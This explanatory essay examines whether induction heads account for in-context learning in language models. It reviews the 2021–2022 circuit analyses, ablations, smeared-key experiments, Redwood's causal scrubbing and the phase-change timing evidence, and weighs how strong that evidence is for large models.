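# Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large language models?

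## What are in-context learning and induction heads, and what is claimed about them?

In-context learning is a language model's use of earlier text in its input to predict or perform better, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An induction head is a small component of the model. When a piece of text appears again, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) proposed that these heads might produce most of the in-context learning in large language models. Their evidence was strong for very small models and indirect for large ones. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) concluded that a different kind of head matters more when a model learns a task from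 a few examples. How far the two results conflict depends a lot on how in-context learning is defined.

### Language models in brief

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257. At each position the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets more of it. The usual measure of error is the loss:

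loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

The loss is measured in nats. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and at 10% the loss is 2.30 nats. Since the loss is a logarithm, a difference between two losses corresponds to a ratio between two probabilities.

The models at issue are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a running total at each position and adds its own result, so at any depth the total is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced induction heads, calls this running total the residual stream.

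A standard layer consists of a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads move information between positions, and each head determines which earlier positions to read from and what to carry over from them. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts each vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or over 9,000 heads in total. To find out what a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means disabling it, for instance by replacing its output with zero or with its average. They then measure how the model's performance changes.

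Elhage and colleagues studied transformers without MLP layers, partly because they had had much less success in understanding those layers. Nobody would deploy these attention-only models outside research, but the best evidence about induction heads comes from them.

### Two senses of in-context learning

In the more familiar sense, in-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 some solved examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved case to complete. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, reprints their translation prompt, which starts with an instruction to translate English to French and ends with "cheese =>". The few-shot version includes solved pairs of English and French words between the two, and the model is correct if it continues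 with the French for cheese. Few-shot accuracy is the share of such items the model gets right.

Few-shot accuracy includes what a model can already do without examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, leans towards recognition and treats in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pre-training.

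In the other sense, in-context learning means that a model predicts later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones, with no task involved. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each position in passages of 1,024 tokens and found that it falls along the passage, roughly as a power law in the position. At the first sentence of a novel, a model has almost nothing to go on. A few hundred tokens later, its input contains the names, the setting and the style, so the next token is on average easier to predict. Part of this fall is due to the nature of text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports the same kind of curve for video, but for images the loss was largest at the first pixels and then again near the centre of the picture.

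Olsson and colleagues chose the second sense, on the ground that it is more general and does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, and they accepted that it fails to isolate particular behaviours. They reduced the whole curve to one number by comparing two positions:

token-loss difference = (average loss at the 50th token) − (average loss at the 500th token)

A higher value means that the model gains more from context. The 2022 paper's "in-context learning score" reverses the subtraction, so a model that gains from context gets a negative score (though one passage in the paper words it in the opposite order). Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and named the quantity "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot performance. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token the language and the type of document are usually clear,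 and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token passages used for testing. Other positions gave much the same results.

In their models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference settles at about 0.4 nats, meaning that the average loss is 0.4 lower at token 500 than at token 50. Because an average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, the geometric mean of the probability on the correct token is higher by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. For example, if the geometric mean is 10% at token 50, it is about 15% at token 500. The improvement can be very uneven, since a name that has already occurred several times may become almost certain while the probabilities of many other tokens hardly change.

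The figure of 0.4 is about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. But Brown and colleagues found that the gap between few-shot and zero-shot results (those with an instruction and no examples) often grows with model size, which makes it hard to treat the two as measures of a single ability. Some of the discrepancy comes from the subtraction, because Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, and a measure that starts at token 50 cancels this advantage out.

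### What an induction head does

The standard notation for the behaviour is [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B stand for any two tokens. When A occurs with B right after it and A later occurs again, an induction head at the second A attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. It can find that B because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded at each position which token came just before it.

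Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, in which the phrase "The Dursleys" recurs. The phrase takes up four tokens, the last of which is "leys". During the early stretch of training in which induction heads form, the loss on a repeated "leys" drops sharply, because the model can now use the earlier occurrence to predict it. Over the same stretch, the model gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" both times it appeared before, so a model with induction heads puts too much probability on another "Dursley". They offer the passage as an anecdote to build intuition, but this error is the one we would expect from a procedure that repeats whatever came next last time.

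The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so an induction head works equally well on a pair of tokens that never occurred together in the training data. A model can also store in its weights that "Barack" is often followed by "Obama", and Elhage and colleagues point out that this requires no attention.

The formal definition of 2022 builds on this independence. The experimenters feed the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it, so that no learned association can help with the prediction. A head counts as an induction head if it does two things on such input:

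- *Prefix matching*: it attends back to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (or of the last few tokens).
- *Copying*: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score measures the first property as the average share of a head's attention that goes to the right token. Real heads' scores fall along a continuum, with a clear group far above chance. This kind of definition is practical because anyone can apply it to a large model without working out the circuitry. However, it only covers literal repetition, which is fairly common in ordinary text, and much of what makes context useful doesn't depend on the same tokens recurring.

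Fuzzy induction is meant to close that gap. The head completes [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* and B\* are merely similar to A and B in meaning or role. If A\* and A are the same word in English and French, such a head can help translate a sentence word by word.

### The claim of 2022

Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads might be the mechanism behind "the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformer models. Their abstract defines in-context learning as loss that falls at later positions in the context. They propose that the heads produce this drop largely through fuzzy induction, using circuits with the same or a similar mechanism to the literal copying found in two-layer models. They call their support "preliminary and indirect evidence" and describe the whole case as relatively strong but not conclusive.

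They also distinguish a weaker claim, that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning, from a stronger one, that the heads contribute the *majority*. The weaker claim nearly follows from the definition, because a head that copies repeated sequences must help wherever text repeats itself. The authors make this argument themselves and note that it leaves the size of the contribution open. The stronger claim is about a share of total in-context learning, so testing it requires first deciding how to measure that total.

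"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its best evidence for each claim in three classes of model, using 34 transformers. In small attention-only models, with one to six layers, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. "Causal" refers mainly to ablation, in which disabling heads one at a time shrank the token-loss difference. In small models with MLP layers, the evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning is also strong and causal, but the evidence that they account for most of it is rated medium and causal. The second rating is lower because an ablated head may have been feeding a later MLP layer, in which case the effect of removing the head doesn't measure its own contribution.

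For large models, the authors rate the evidence for both claims as medium. The evidence that induction heads account for some in-context learning is correlational and mechanistic. The heads appear in the same early window of training in which the token-loss difference jumps, and how they are known to work gives a reason to expect that they help. The evidence that they account for the majority is only correlational, so the equal ratings seem generous to the stronger claim. If two things appear together in training, one may cause all, half or a small part of the other, or some third change may cause both. The authors acknowledge that their correlations could be confounded.

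The label "large" is also loose, since the class runs from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. Its six-layer model has the same width and number of heads per layer as the biggest of the small models with MLPs. The authors could examine the small models more closely. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations, all on small models, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than the size of the model.

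### What a verdict depends on

Much of the later disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured. Yin and Steinhardt describe induction heads as the prevailing explanation of *few-shot* learning and cite the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues as a source of that view, although that paper's central measurements concern the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues partly invited this extension by writing that general loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks, and by looking for induction heads that handle task-like patterns. Evidence that few-shot accuracy depends on other heads therefore counts against a popular reading of the hypothesis, but may not count against the hypothesis as first stated.

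The definition of an induction head matters almost as much. Under the random-token test, any head that copies literally counts as an induction head, whatever else it does. Some heads score fairly high both on this test and as function-vector heads, which output a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Ablating "the induction heads" may therefore also disable part of the function-vector mechanism. Broadening the definition to include every form of fuzzy induction brings more in-context learning under it, but makes the claim that induction is responsible less informative.

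The causal evidence from 2022 also comes from models with at most six layers, while the hypothesis is about models with dozens of layers or more. Olsson and colleagues found the most compelling alternative to be that larger models, with their additional heads, have more room for other mechanisms that combine heads across layers, and that above some size those mechanisms could together account for more of the gain from context than induction heads do.

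## How do induction heads work, and why are they credited with in-context learning in small models?

The evidence for induction heads is strongest in small models because researchers could trace the mechanism in their weights. The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers. The experiments from 2021 and 2022 mostly disrupt one of these heads, or give the model another way to do what that head does, and measure the change in loss.

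### How a head selects and copies

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. When the model processes position i, the score for reading from an earlier position j is a dot product:

score(i, j) = (query at i) · (key at j)

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

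Elhage and colleagues divide this computation into two circuits. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines how an attended token changes the prediction. The two use different weights, so researchers can change what a head copies without changing where it attends, or vice versa.

In a one-layer model, the vector at each position holds only the token there and some information about its position. The attention score can therefore depend on the current token, the candidate token and the distance between them. It can't depend on which token came just before the candidate, which is the information induction requires.

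Induction predicts B after the sequence A B C A and C after A C B A, because those tokens followed the earlier A. But a one-layer head at the final A computes its score for B from the same two tokens, A and B, in both sequences, so that score can't show whether B followed the earlier A. A head that always read from two positions back would get both right, but it would fail if the distance between the two As changed.

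A one-layer model can learn which tokens tend to go together. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model (without MLP layers) as a collection of "skip-trigrams", rules by which a token A somewhere earlier in the text makes C more likely after B. Many of these rules copy tokens, and 10 of the 12 heads in the model they examined showed significant copying, but these heads copy a token only to places where it is plausible given the statistics of the training data. The rules also interfere with one another. A head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because attending to "keep" has the same effect on the output whichever word the head attends from.

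### The two-head circuit

With a second layer, one head can prepare information for another. On the sequence A B C A, the circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends to the A just before it and adds A's identity to the residual stream there. It writes to different dimensions from those that hold B, so the position now carries both.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the final A from the current token, which is A.
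3. It computes its keys from the dimensions that the previous-token head wrote to. The key at B therefore encodes A, and it matches the query.
4. The head attends to B, and its OV circuit raises B's logit.

Elhage and colleagues call the third step K-composition because the output of an earlier head goes into the keys of a later one. In Q-composition and V-composition, it goes into the queries and values, respectively. Because of K-composition, B's own identity doesn't affect the attention score, although it determines what the head copies. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

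Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the match gives B a score of 5 and the other three positions score 0. B then receives

e^5 / (e^5 + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4 ≈ 0.98

of the attention. Suppose also that full attention would add 4 to B's logit, in a vocabulary of ten tokens whose other logits are all zero. With 98% of the attention, the head adds about 3.92, and the probability of B becomes

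e^3.92 / (e^3.92 + 9) = 50.4 / 59.4 ≈ 0.85

The remaining 2% of the attention raises A and C too little to change the rounded result. Without the head, each of the ten tokens would have a probability of 0.10, so the head reduces the loss from 2.30 nats to 0.16 when B comes next. If another token comes next, the head has made the prediction worse, as in the "Mrs Potter" example, because that token's probability has dropped below 0.02 and the loss is about 4.1 nats.

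Real induction heads are often less simple. Many match on several preceding tokens at once, which makes a false match less likely.

Some models also produce this behaviour through a second mechanism, which uses token positions. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of it in GPT-2. An earlier head at the final A attends to the first A and copies that token's *position* into the current vector. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and uses it in its query, so it attends to the token right after the first A. This is called Q-composition, and it only works if the residual stream contains positional information. Anthropic's models and models with the popular rotary encoding don't put that information there. The behavioural definition of an induction head covers this mechanism too, but a search for previous-token heads would miss it.

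### The prefix-matching score

The score that picks out candidate heads follows from the third and fourth steps. Take a block of L random tokens and show it to the model twice in a row. The token at position i in the second copy also occurred at position i − L, so an induction head should attend to position i − L + 1. The score is the average share of attention that goes there:

prefix-matching score = (1/L) × Σ attention(i, i − L + 1), summed over i from L + 1 to 2L

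Olsson and colleagues used blocks of 25 tokens, repeated each block four times after a start-of-sequence token, and averaged over ten sequences. With four copies, a token can have more than one earlier occurrence, and attention to the token after any of them counts toward the score. A head that puts all its attention on those tokens scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far would score about 0.03.

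A separate score measures copying. Both scores measure only behaviour, so a head could do well on them through a different mechanism. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the scores correlated well with measures they computed directly from the weights.

### Reading the circuit from the weights

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues analyzed a single two-layer attention-only model. They first measured how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. K-composition with a previous-token head stood out, and the second-layer heads involved were the ones that attended like induction heads.

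They then tested whether the weights match the theory. If a matrix tends to map tokens to themselves, its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. The theory predicts mostly positive eigenvalues in the OV circuit, because it copies tokens, and in the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head, because it matches a token with itself. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end of both measures.

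This could look circular, since the heads first attracted attention for their strong K-composition. Elhage and colleagues reply that strong composition doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, which seems right. They also concede that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

They later corrected one of their diagrams because a software bug had hidden some of the composition between heads. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head was unaffected, but the circuit was more complex than it first appeared.

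The weights show how induction heads work but not how much they contribute to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues argue by elimination that induction heads account for most in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models. The only other candidate they see is the plain copying head, and one-layer models have many of those but never develop much in-context learning. They consider this argument weak evidence on its own.

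### Redwood's replication

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reported a replication in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Redwood reliably found the same pair of heads in two-layer attention-only models. To test the description of these heads, the researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the change in loss with that from ablating the head. If the idealised pattern captures what the head does, using it should avoid nearly all of the increase in loss that ablation causes.

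For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a pattern that attends only to the first token and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%. Including matches in which two tokens in a row recur added another 10 percentage points. So the simple description of the previous-token head is almost complete, while about a quarter of the induction head's effect depends on attention that these rules don't capture.

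A later Redwood post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests the standard account more strictly. The replication had idealised where a head attends. Causal scrubbing instead replaces every input that the account treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the account is right, the loss should barely change.

The researchers used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, and measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to be useful. This loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when they ran both induction heads on unrelated text, so the heads matter for these predictions. They expressed each result as a share of this 0.053 increase.

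The textbook circuit makes three claims about what the induction heads read, and the researchers tested each one separately before combining them:

| What the account allows the induction heads to use | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Values: only the attended token itself | 90% |
| Keys: only the previous token, through the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries: only the current token itself | 51% |
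| All three restrictions together | 35% |

The queries were the biggest problem. Three other first-layer heads in this model attend mostly to copies of the current token, which changes the vector the induction heads use to form their queries. Once the researchers allowed for these heads and for matches on the last three tokens, they recovered 86% with a fairly specific account and 91% with a looser one.

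The 35% result is consistent with the replication's 99% and 65%, because the replication didn't change the inputs to the heads' values and tested one head at a time. But the 35% result does show that the textbook circuit is a simplification, even in a two-layer model. The people who described the circuit in the 2022 paper already knew this. When Redwood's researchers told some of them about the experiment and asked them to predict the result, their guesses were roughly right.

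### Removing one head at a time

Olsson and colleagues used ablations to measure directly how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. For each ablation, they disabled a single head in one saved snapshot of a small model and measured the loss on 10,000 passages.

Their ablations are "pattern-preserving". They run the model once and record where every head attends, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to attend exactly as before. This removes the ablated head's contribution to the prediction, along with anything later heads would have copied from it, but doesn't change where the later heads attend.

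In an ordinary ablation, removing the previous-token head would also disable the induction heads that depend on it, but here they keep attending to the right tokens. The effect of the whole circuit is therefore attributed to the induction heads, and the measurements are a poor guide to the importance of previous-token heads.

For the attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues conclude that almost all of the token-loss difference appears to come from induction heads. The pattern begins during the short period early in training when the heads form, and it lasts until training ends.

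Ablating most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Their explanation is that the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from context. When ablation damages the first ability, context can improve predictions more, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens. The measure can therefore change without a change in the model's ability to use context.

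Removing heads one at a time can also understate their combined importance, because if two heads do similar work, the model may lose little when either one is removed. There was also an unexplained exception in the six-layer attention-only model, where a head that isn't an induction head develops in the second half of training. Ablating it has an effect much like undoing the change that induction heads brought about.

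### Giving one layer a shortcut

Olsson and colleagues also tested the theory from the opposite direction. If one-layer models lack in-context learning because they can't form induction heads, then a change that makes induction possible in one layer should supply it. They altered the keys so that each head h can mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

new key at j = σ(α_h) × (key at j) + (1 − σ(α_h)) × (key at j − 1)

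The model learns a number α_h for each head, and the function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key. When σ(α_h) is close to 0, the key at B in our example is the key of the A before it, so a query for A at the end of the sequence matches at B. A single head can then perform induction without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues call this a "smeared key".

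A one-layer model with smeared keys developed in-context learning, while an ordinary one-layer model trained in the same way didn't. In a two-layer model with smeared keys, in-context learning appeared earlier in training than in its ordinary counterpart. If induction heads were just one of several major causes, we might have expected part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time.

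This is more convincing than the observation that one-layer models do badly, because they differ from deeper models in many ways. But the change also allows behavior other than induction. For example, a smeared head could attend to whatever followed "Mr", regardless of the current token, and copy the name. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. A bigger model may also have other mechanisms, and its mechanism may change during training.

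### What changes with MLP layers

The ablation results are easiest to interpret in attention-only models because, apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a sum of one term for each head and a "direct path" term that runs straight from the current token to the output. The direct path contains no information about earlier tokens, so any in-context learning must come from the heads. With attention held fixed, ablating a head just subtracts every term it takes part in. The case is strong in these models because this breakdown of the logits, the analysis of the weights and the smeared keys all support the same answer.

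MLP layers make it harder to measure a head's importance by ablation because they transform their input nonlinearly. Olsson and colleagues give two examples. Ablating a head may shift the typical input of a later MLP layer and disrupt its neurons, so the loss gets worse even though the head did nothing important. Or an MLP mechanism may draw on two heads but still work reasonably well with one, so each head looks dispensable when ablated alone. The size of the ablation effect alone doesn't show which of these errors has occurred.

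The other arguments are also weaker for models with MLP layers. As of 2022, Olsson and colleagues couldn't reverse engineer induction heads in these models, so they had no equivalent of the 2021 analysis. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so they could contain many mechanisms that a study of attention heads would miss. The argument that plain copying heads are the only alternative also no longer holds.

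Measurements on small models with MLPs looked much the same overall as those on attention-only models, but Olsson and colleagues treat them as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning. There were also some exceptions to the overall pattern. Ablation effects in the four-layer model were much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model, and removing one induction head in the six-layer model changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others.

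## What evidence was offered that the same holds in large models?

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied mostly on the timing of changes during training. They also described three heads in their largest model that do more than literal copying, and they argued by analogy with the small models. They did not run ablations or trace a circuit in the large models.

### The models

The six "full-scale" models come from a series that Anthropic also used for other projects. All have MLP layers and take in up to 8,192 tokens at a time. The parameter counts below exclude the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into vectors.

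| Layers | Parameters | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 20 | 200 |
| 16 | 810 million | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 48 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 |

Even the largest model studied has less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3, although the hypothesis is meant to apply to state-of-the-art models.

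Anthropic trained each large model once and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, at step 32 and at every doubling up to step 131,072, plus one or two at the end. This gave 15 checkpoints per model, or 14 for the largest. The small models had 200 each, saved at equal intervals.

A full set of ablations for the 40-layer model would have required 22,400 ablations, one for each of 1,600 heads at each of 14 checkpoints. Ablating only the highest-scoring heads at the final checkpoint would have required far less compute, and it would have tested the hypothesis more directly than anything else in the paper. Yin and Steinhardt later ablated heads in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

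Olsson and colleagues graded each of their arguments separately for each class of model. For the large models, the grades were:

| Argument | Induction heads cause some in-context learning | They cause most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing during training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Weak, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | No evidence | No evidence |
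| Examples of abstract behaviour | Plausibility | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Medium, mechanistic | No evidence |
| Similarity to small models | Analogy | Analogy |

Only the timing argument has a medium grade for the stronger claim, so that claim depends mainly on how much we can infer from two things happening at the same time.

### The phase change

In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between token 50 and token 500 stays below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. This means that the geometric mean of the probability on the correct token is at most 16% higher at token 500 than at token 50. By about 5 billion tokens of training, the difference has risen to roughly 0.4 nats, and it stays there until training ends.

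Olsson and colleagues call this stretch the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. They say that over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms during it. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 would be only about 63% of the total, so the starting value must usually be under 0.1. For a large model, the phase change ends after perhaps 1–2% of training.

In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rise abruptly, which means that induction heads form. The training loss also briefly falls faster, which makes a small bump in a curve that is otherwise smooth and convex. Since the loss is an average over very many tokens, a visible bump implies that the model's predictions have changed in many places. Learning a skill such as arithmetic would change the loss far too little to notice on the same curve.

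The overall pattern of predictions also changes direction. For each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage. They then reduced these lists of losses to two dimensions, so a model's training appears as a path on a plane. The path turns sharply during the phase change. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, show no bump or turn.

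The researchers chose the window's limits from the slope of the token-loss difference, so this difference necessarily rises inside the window. The evidence is that the change in prefix-matching scores, the bump and the turn also occur inside it.

They also checked for outside causes. The window doesn't appear to match any scheduled change in the training settings, and small models trained only on books went through the same phase change. The first point is somewhat inconsistent with the technical details, which place the phase change in small models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. That overlaps with the ramp-up in the learning rate (the size of each training update), which lasted for the first 1.5 billion. The ramp-up is still unlikely to be the whole cause, because the small one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change.

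### Other explanations for the timing

The argument for a causal link is that two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models, and the simplest other explanation is that induction heads produce the improvement. Olsson and colleagues accept that there is almost certainly some connection, but they list three reasons not to take this explanation for granted.

The large models have few checkpoints. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion training tokens, just before the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For models of up to 16 layers, the next two checkpoints are at about 4.3 billion and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls within the window. In the 24- and 40-layer models, the number of tokens per step increases after step 2,048, so the later checkpoints are even further apart.

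In large models, the data show only that induction heads form and the token-loss difference rises within the same doubling or so of training. If the heads formed at 2.3 billion tokens and the difference didn't rise until 4.1 billion, both changes would fall between the same two checkpoints and look simultaneous. A small model has about 50 checkpoints in an interval that wide, so the delay would be obvious. The close match in timing has therefore been shown only in small models.

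Other researchers can't easily fill this gap with public models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found only one family of open models, Pythia, with checkpoints early enough to study when the heads form. The earliest checkpoint of OLMo, another open family, comes after 4 billion tokens of training, when the heads have probably already formed.

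A shared cause could also produce the coincidence. The phase change might be the point at which a model learns to pass information from heads in one layer to heads in later layers. That would make induction heads possible, along with many other mechanisms that combine several heads. In-context learning would then improve at the same time, but induction heads might account for only part of the improvement.

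The smeared-key experiment counts against this alternative in small models, because a one-layer model improved once a single head could perform induction, even though it had no second layer to pass information to. But the researchers report smeared keys only for models with one and two layers. A 40-layer model has far more pairs of heads that could work together, so the alternative is more plausible there.

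The agreement between models of different sizes also adds less than it seems to. In models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings predict when induction heads form:

training tokens seen when the heads form ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of text sequences per training step, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986. Model size was the only factor tested that made no significant difference.

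The six large models of 2022 had the same context length, were trained on the same text in the same order and, up to step 2,048, processed the same number of tokens per step. We would therefore expect induction heads to form at about the same point in all six, whatever the heads do for the model, as would anything else whose timing depends on the training settings and not on size. The shared timing is therefore closer to one observation than to six independent ones. The formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning still happen at about the same point within each model, which needs an explanation, and the scarcity of checkpoints matters most for this evidence.

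The equation doesn't fit the 2022 models exactly. They processed about a million tokens per step, or about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. For that batch size, the equation gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, much earlier than the reported window. Differences in architecture or learning-rate schedule may explain the gap, but it is still a reason to rely more on the finding about model size than on the exact coefficients.

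Based on the equation, a better test than comparing model sizes would be to train otherwise identical models with different batch sizes and see whether the jump in the token-loss difference still happens when the induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues used batch size to change when the heads form, but they tracked how well the models copy and left any effect on in-context learning more broadly to later work. Even a perfect match in timing wouldn't rule out a shared cause, because changing the batch size could also shift when the models learn other mechanisms.

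The third reason for caution is that a constant token-loss difference over the rest of training doesn't mean that the mechanisms behind it stay the same. The loss at token 50 continues to fall, so the loss at token 500 must fall by just as much to keep the difference at 0.4. The easy gains come early, and later ones probably require more sophisticated processing. New mechanisms could therefore come to do much of the in-context learning while the difference stays constant. Olsson and colleagues find it mysterious that the growing ability to use context so exactly offsets the growing difficulty of further gains.

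They conclude that their argument is stronger for the phase change itself than for the end of training. This is a large concession, because people use models that have finished training, and at least 98% of a large model's training comes after the phase change. Models can also improve in other ways while the token-loss difference stays flat. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy started to rise around the time induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training.

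### Three heads in the largest model

To show that induction heads can do more than copy literally, Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract. They present three from the 40-layer model, one of which mainly copies and serves as a baseline.

The copying score in the table runs from −1, for a head that raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the logit of the token it attends to.

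| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Template matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The researchers ran the literal-copying head on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, with the paragraph's opening sentences repeated at the end. The head helped predict repeated names such as "Dursley", the recurring phrase "a small son" and the repeated sentences in full. Each time, it attended to the earlier occurrence.

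The example for the translation head is one sentence about a temple, given in English, then French, then German. As the model processes the later versions, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next. Its attention moves through the earlier sentence roughly in order, except where the languages differ in word order or in the number of tokens per word. This is close to the hypothesis's fuzzy induction, because the head finds the right place by meaning.

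The head contributes to the correct translation overall, but it doesn't always raise that translation's logit directly. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further. If so, the head finds the relevant word and other components do some of the translating, which makes it harder to say how much of the result is due to induction. The researchers say all three heads score highly on both tests, but 0.20 is a weak copying score, and the definition of an induction head sets no threshold.

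The artificial task for the template-matching head uses lines of two words, a colon and a number. The number is 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. To predict the number, the model has to infer from earlier lines which number goes with each combination.

Literal induction does badly on this task. Every label follows a colon, so a head that matches only the current token cannot distinguish between the earlier lines. A head that matches the last two tokens would match "January bird" with "grey bird", which has the wrong label. The template-matching head instead attends mainly to "April fish", which shares no word with "January bird" but belongs to the same category.

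On a range of similar problems, about 65% of this head's attention from the colons went to the correct positions. Since the category of each line is random, a head that attended only to earlier labels and ignored the words would put about 25% of its attention on the correct labels. A head that distinguished months from colours but ignored the second word would reach about 50%. So the head appears to use both words, although not reliably. The right label is already in the prompt, so once the head has found a matching line, it only has to copy that line's label to give the answer.

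Olsson and colleagues suggest two ways one head could both copy random tokens and match by meaning. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general procedure, much as "translating" from English to English leaves a sentence unchanged. Or the head may copy literally when it reads the original tokens, and match more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added, such as a representation that a word shares with its French equivalent. They couldn't test either idea in models with MLP layers.

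The three chosen examples show that at least two heads in a 13-billion-parameter model pass a test for literal copying and also match text by meaning or category. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, because one objection is that a head that can copy random tokens must be too simple to do anything else. The researchers call the examples anecdotal and claim only that they make the hypothesis plausible.

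We can't tell from these examples how common such heads are among the model's 1,600, or how much the model depends on them. Attention patterns show where a head reads from, not what the model would lose without it. Other heads might do the same work, or do it better. Because the researchers selected the examples for being interesting, we can't use them to estimate the share of in-context learning that these heads explain.

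Literal induction heads, at least, are clearly widespread in larger models. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum applied the definition to two public model families, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. He found likely induction heads in both, including in a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, mostly in the middle and later layers.

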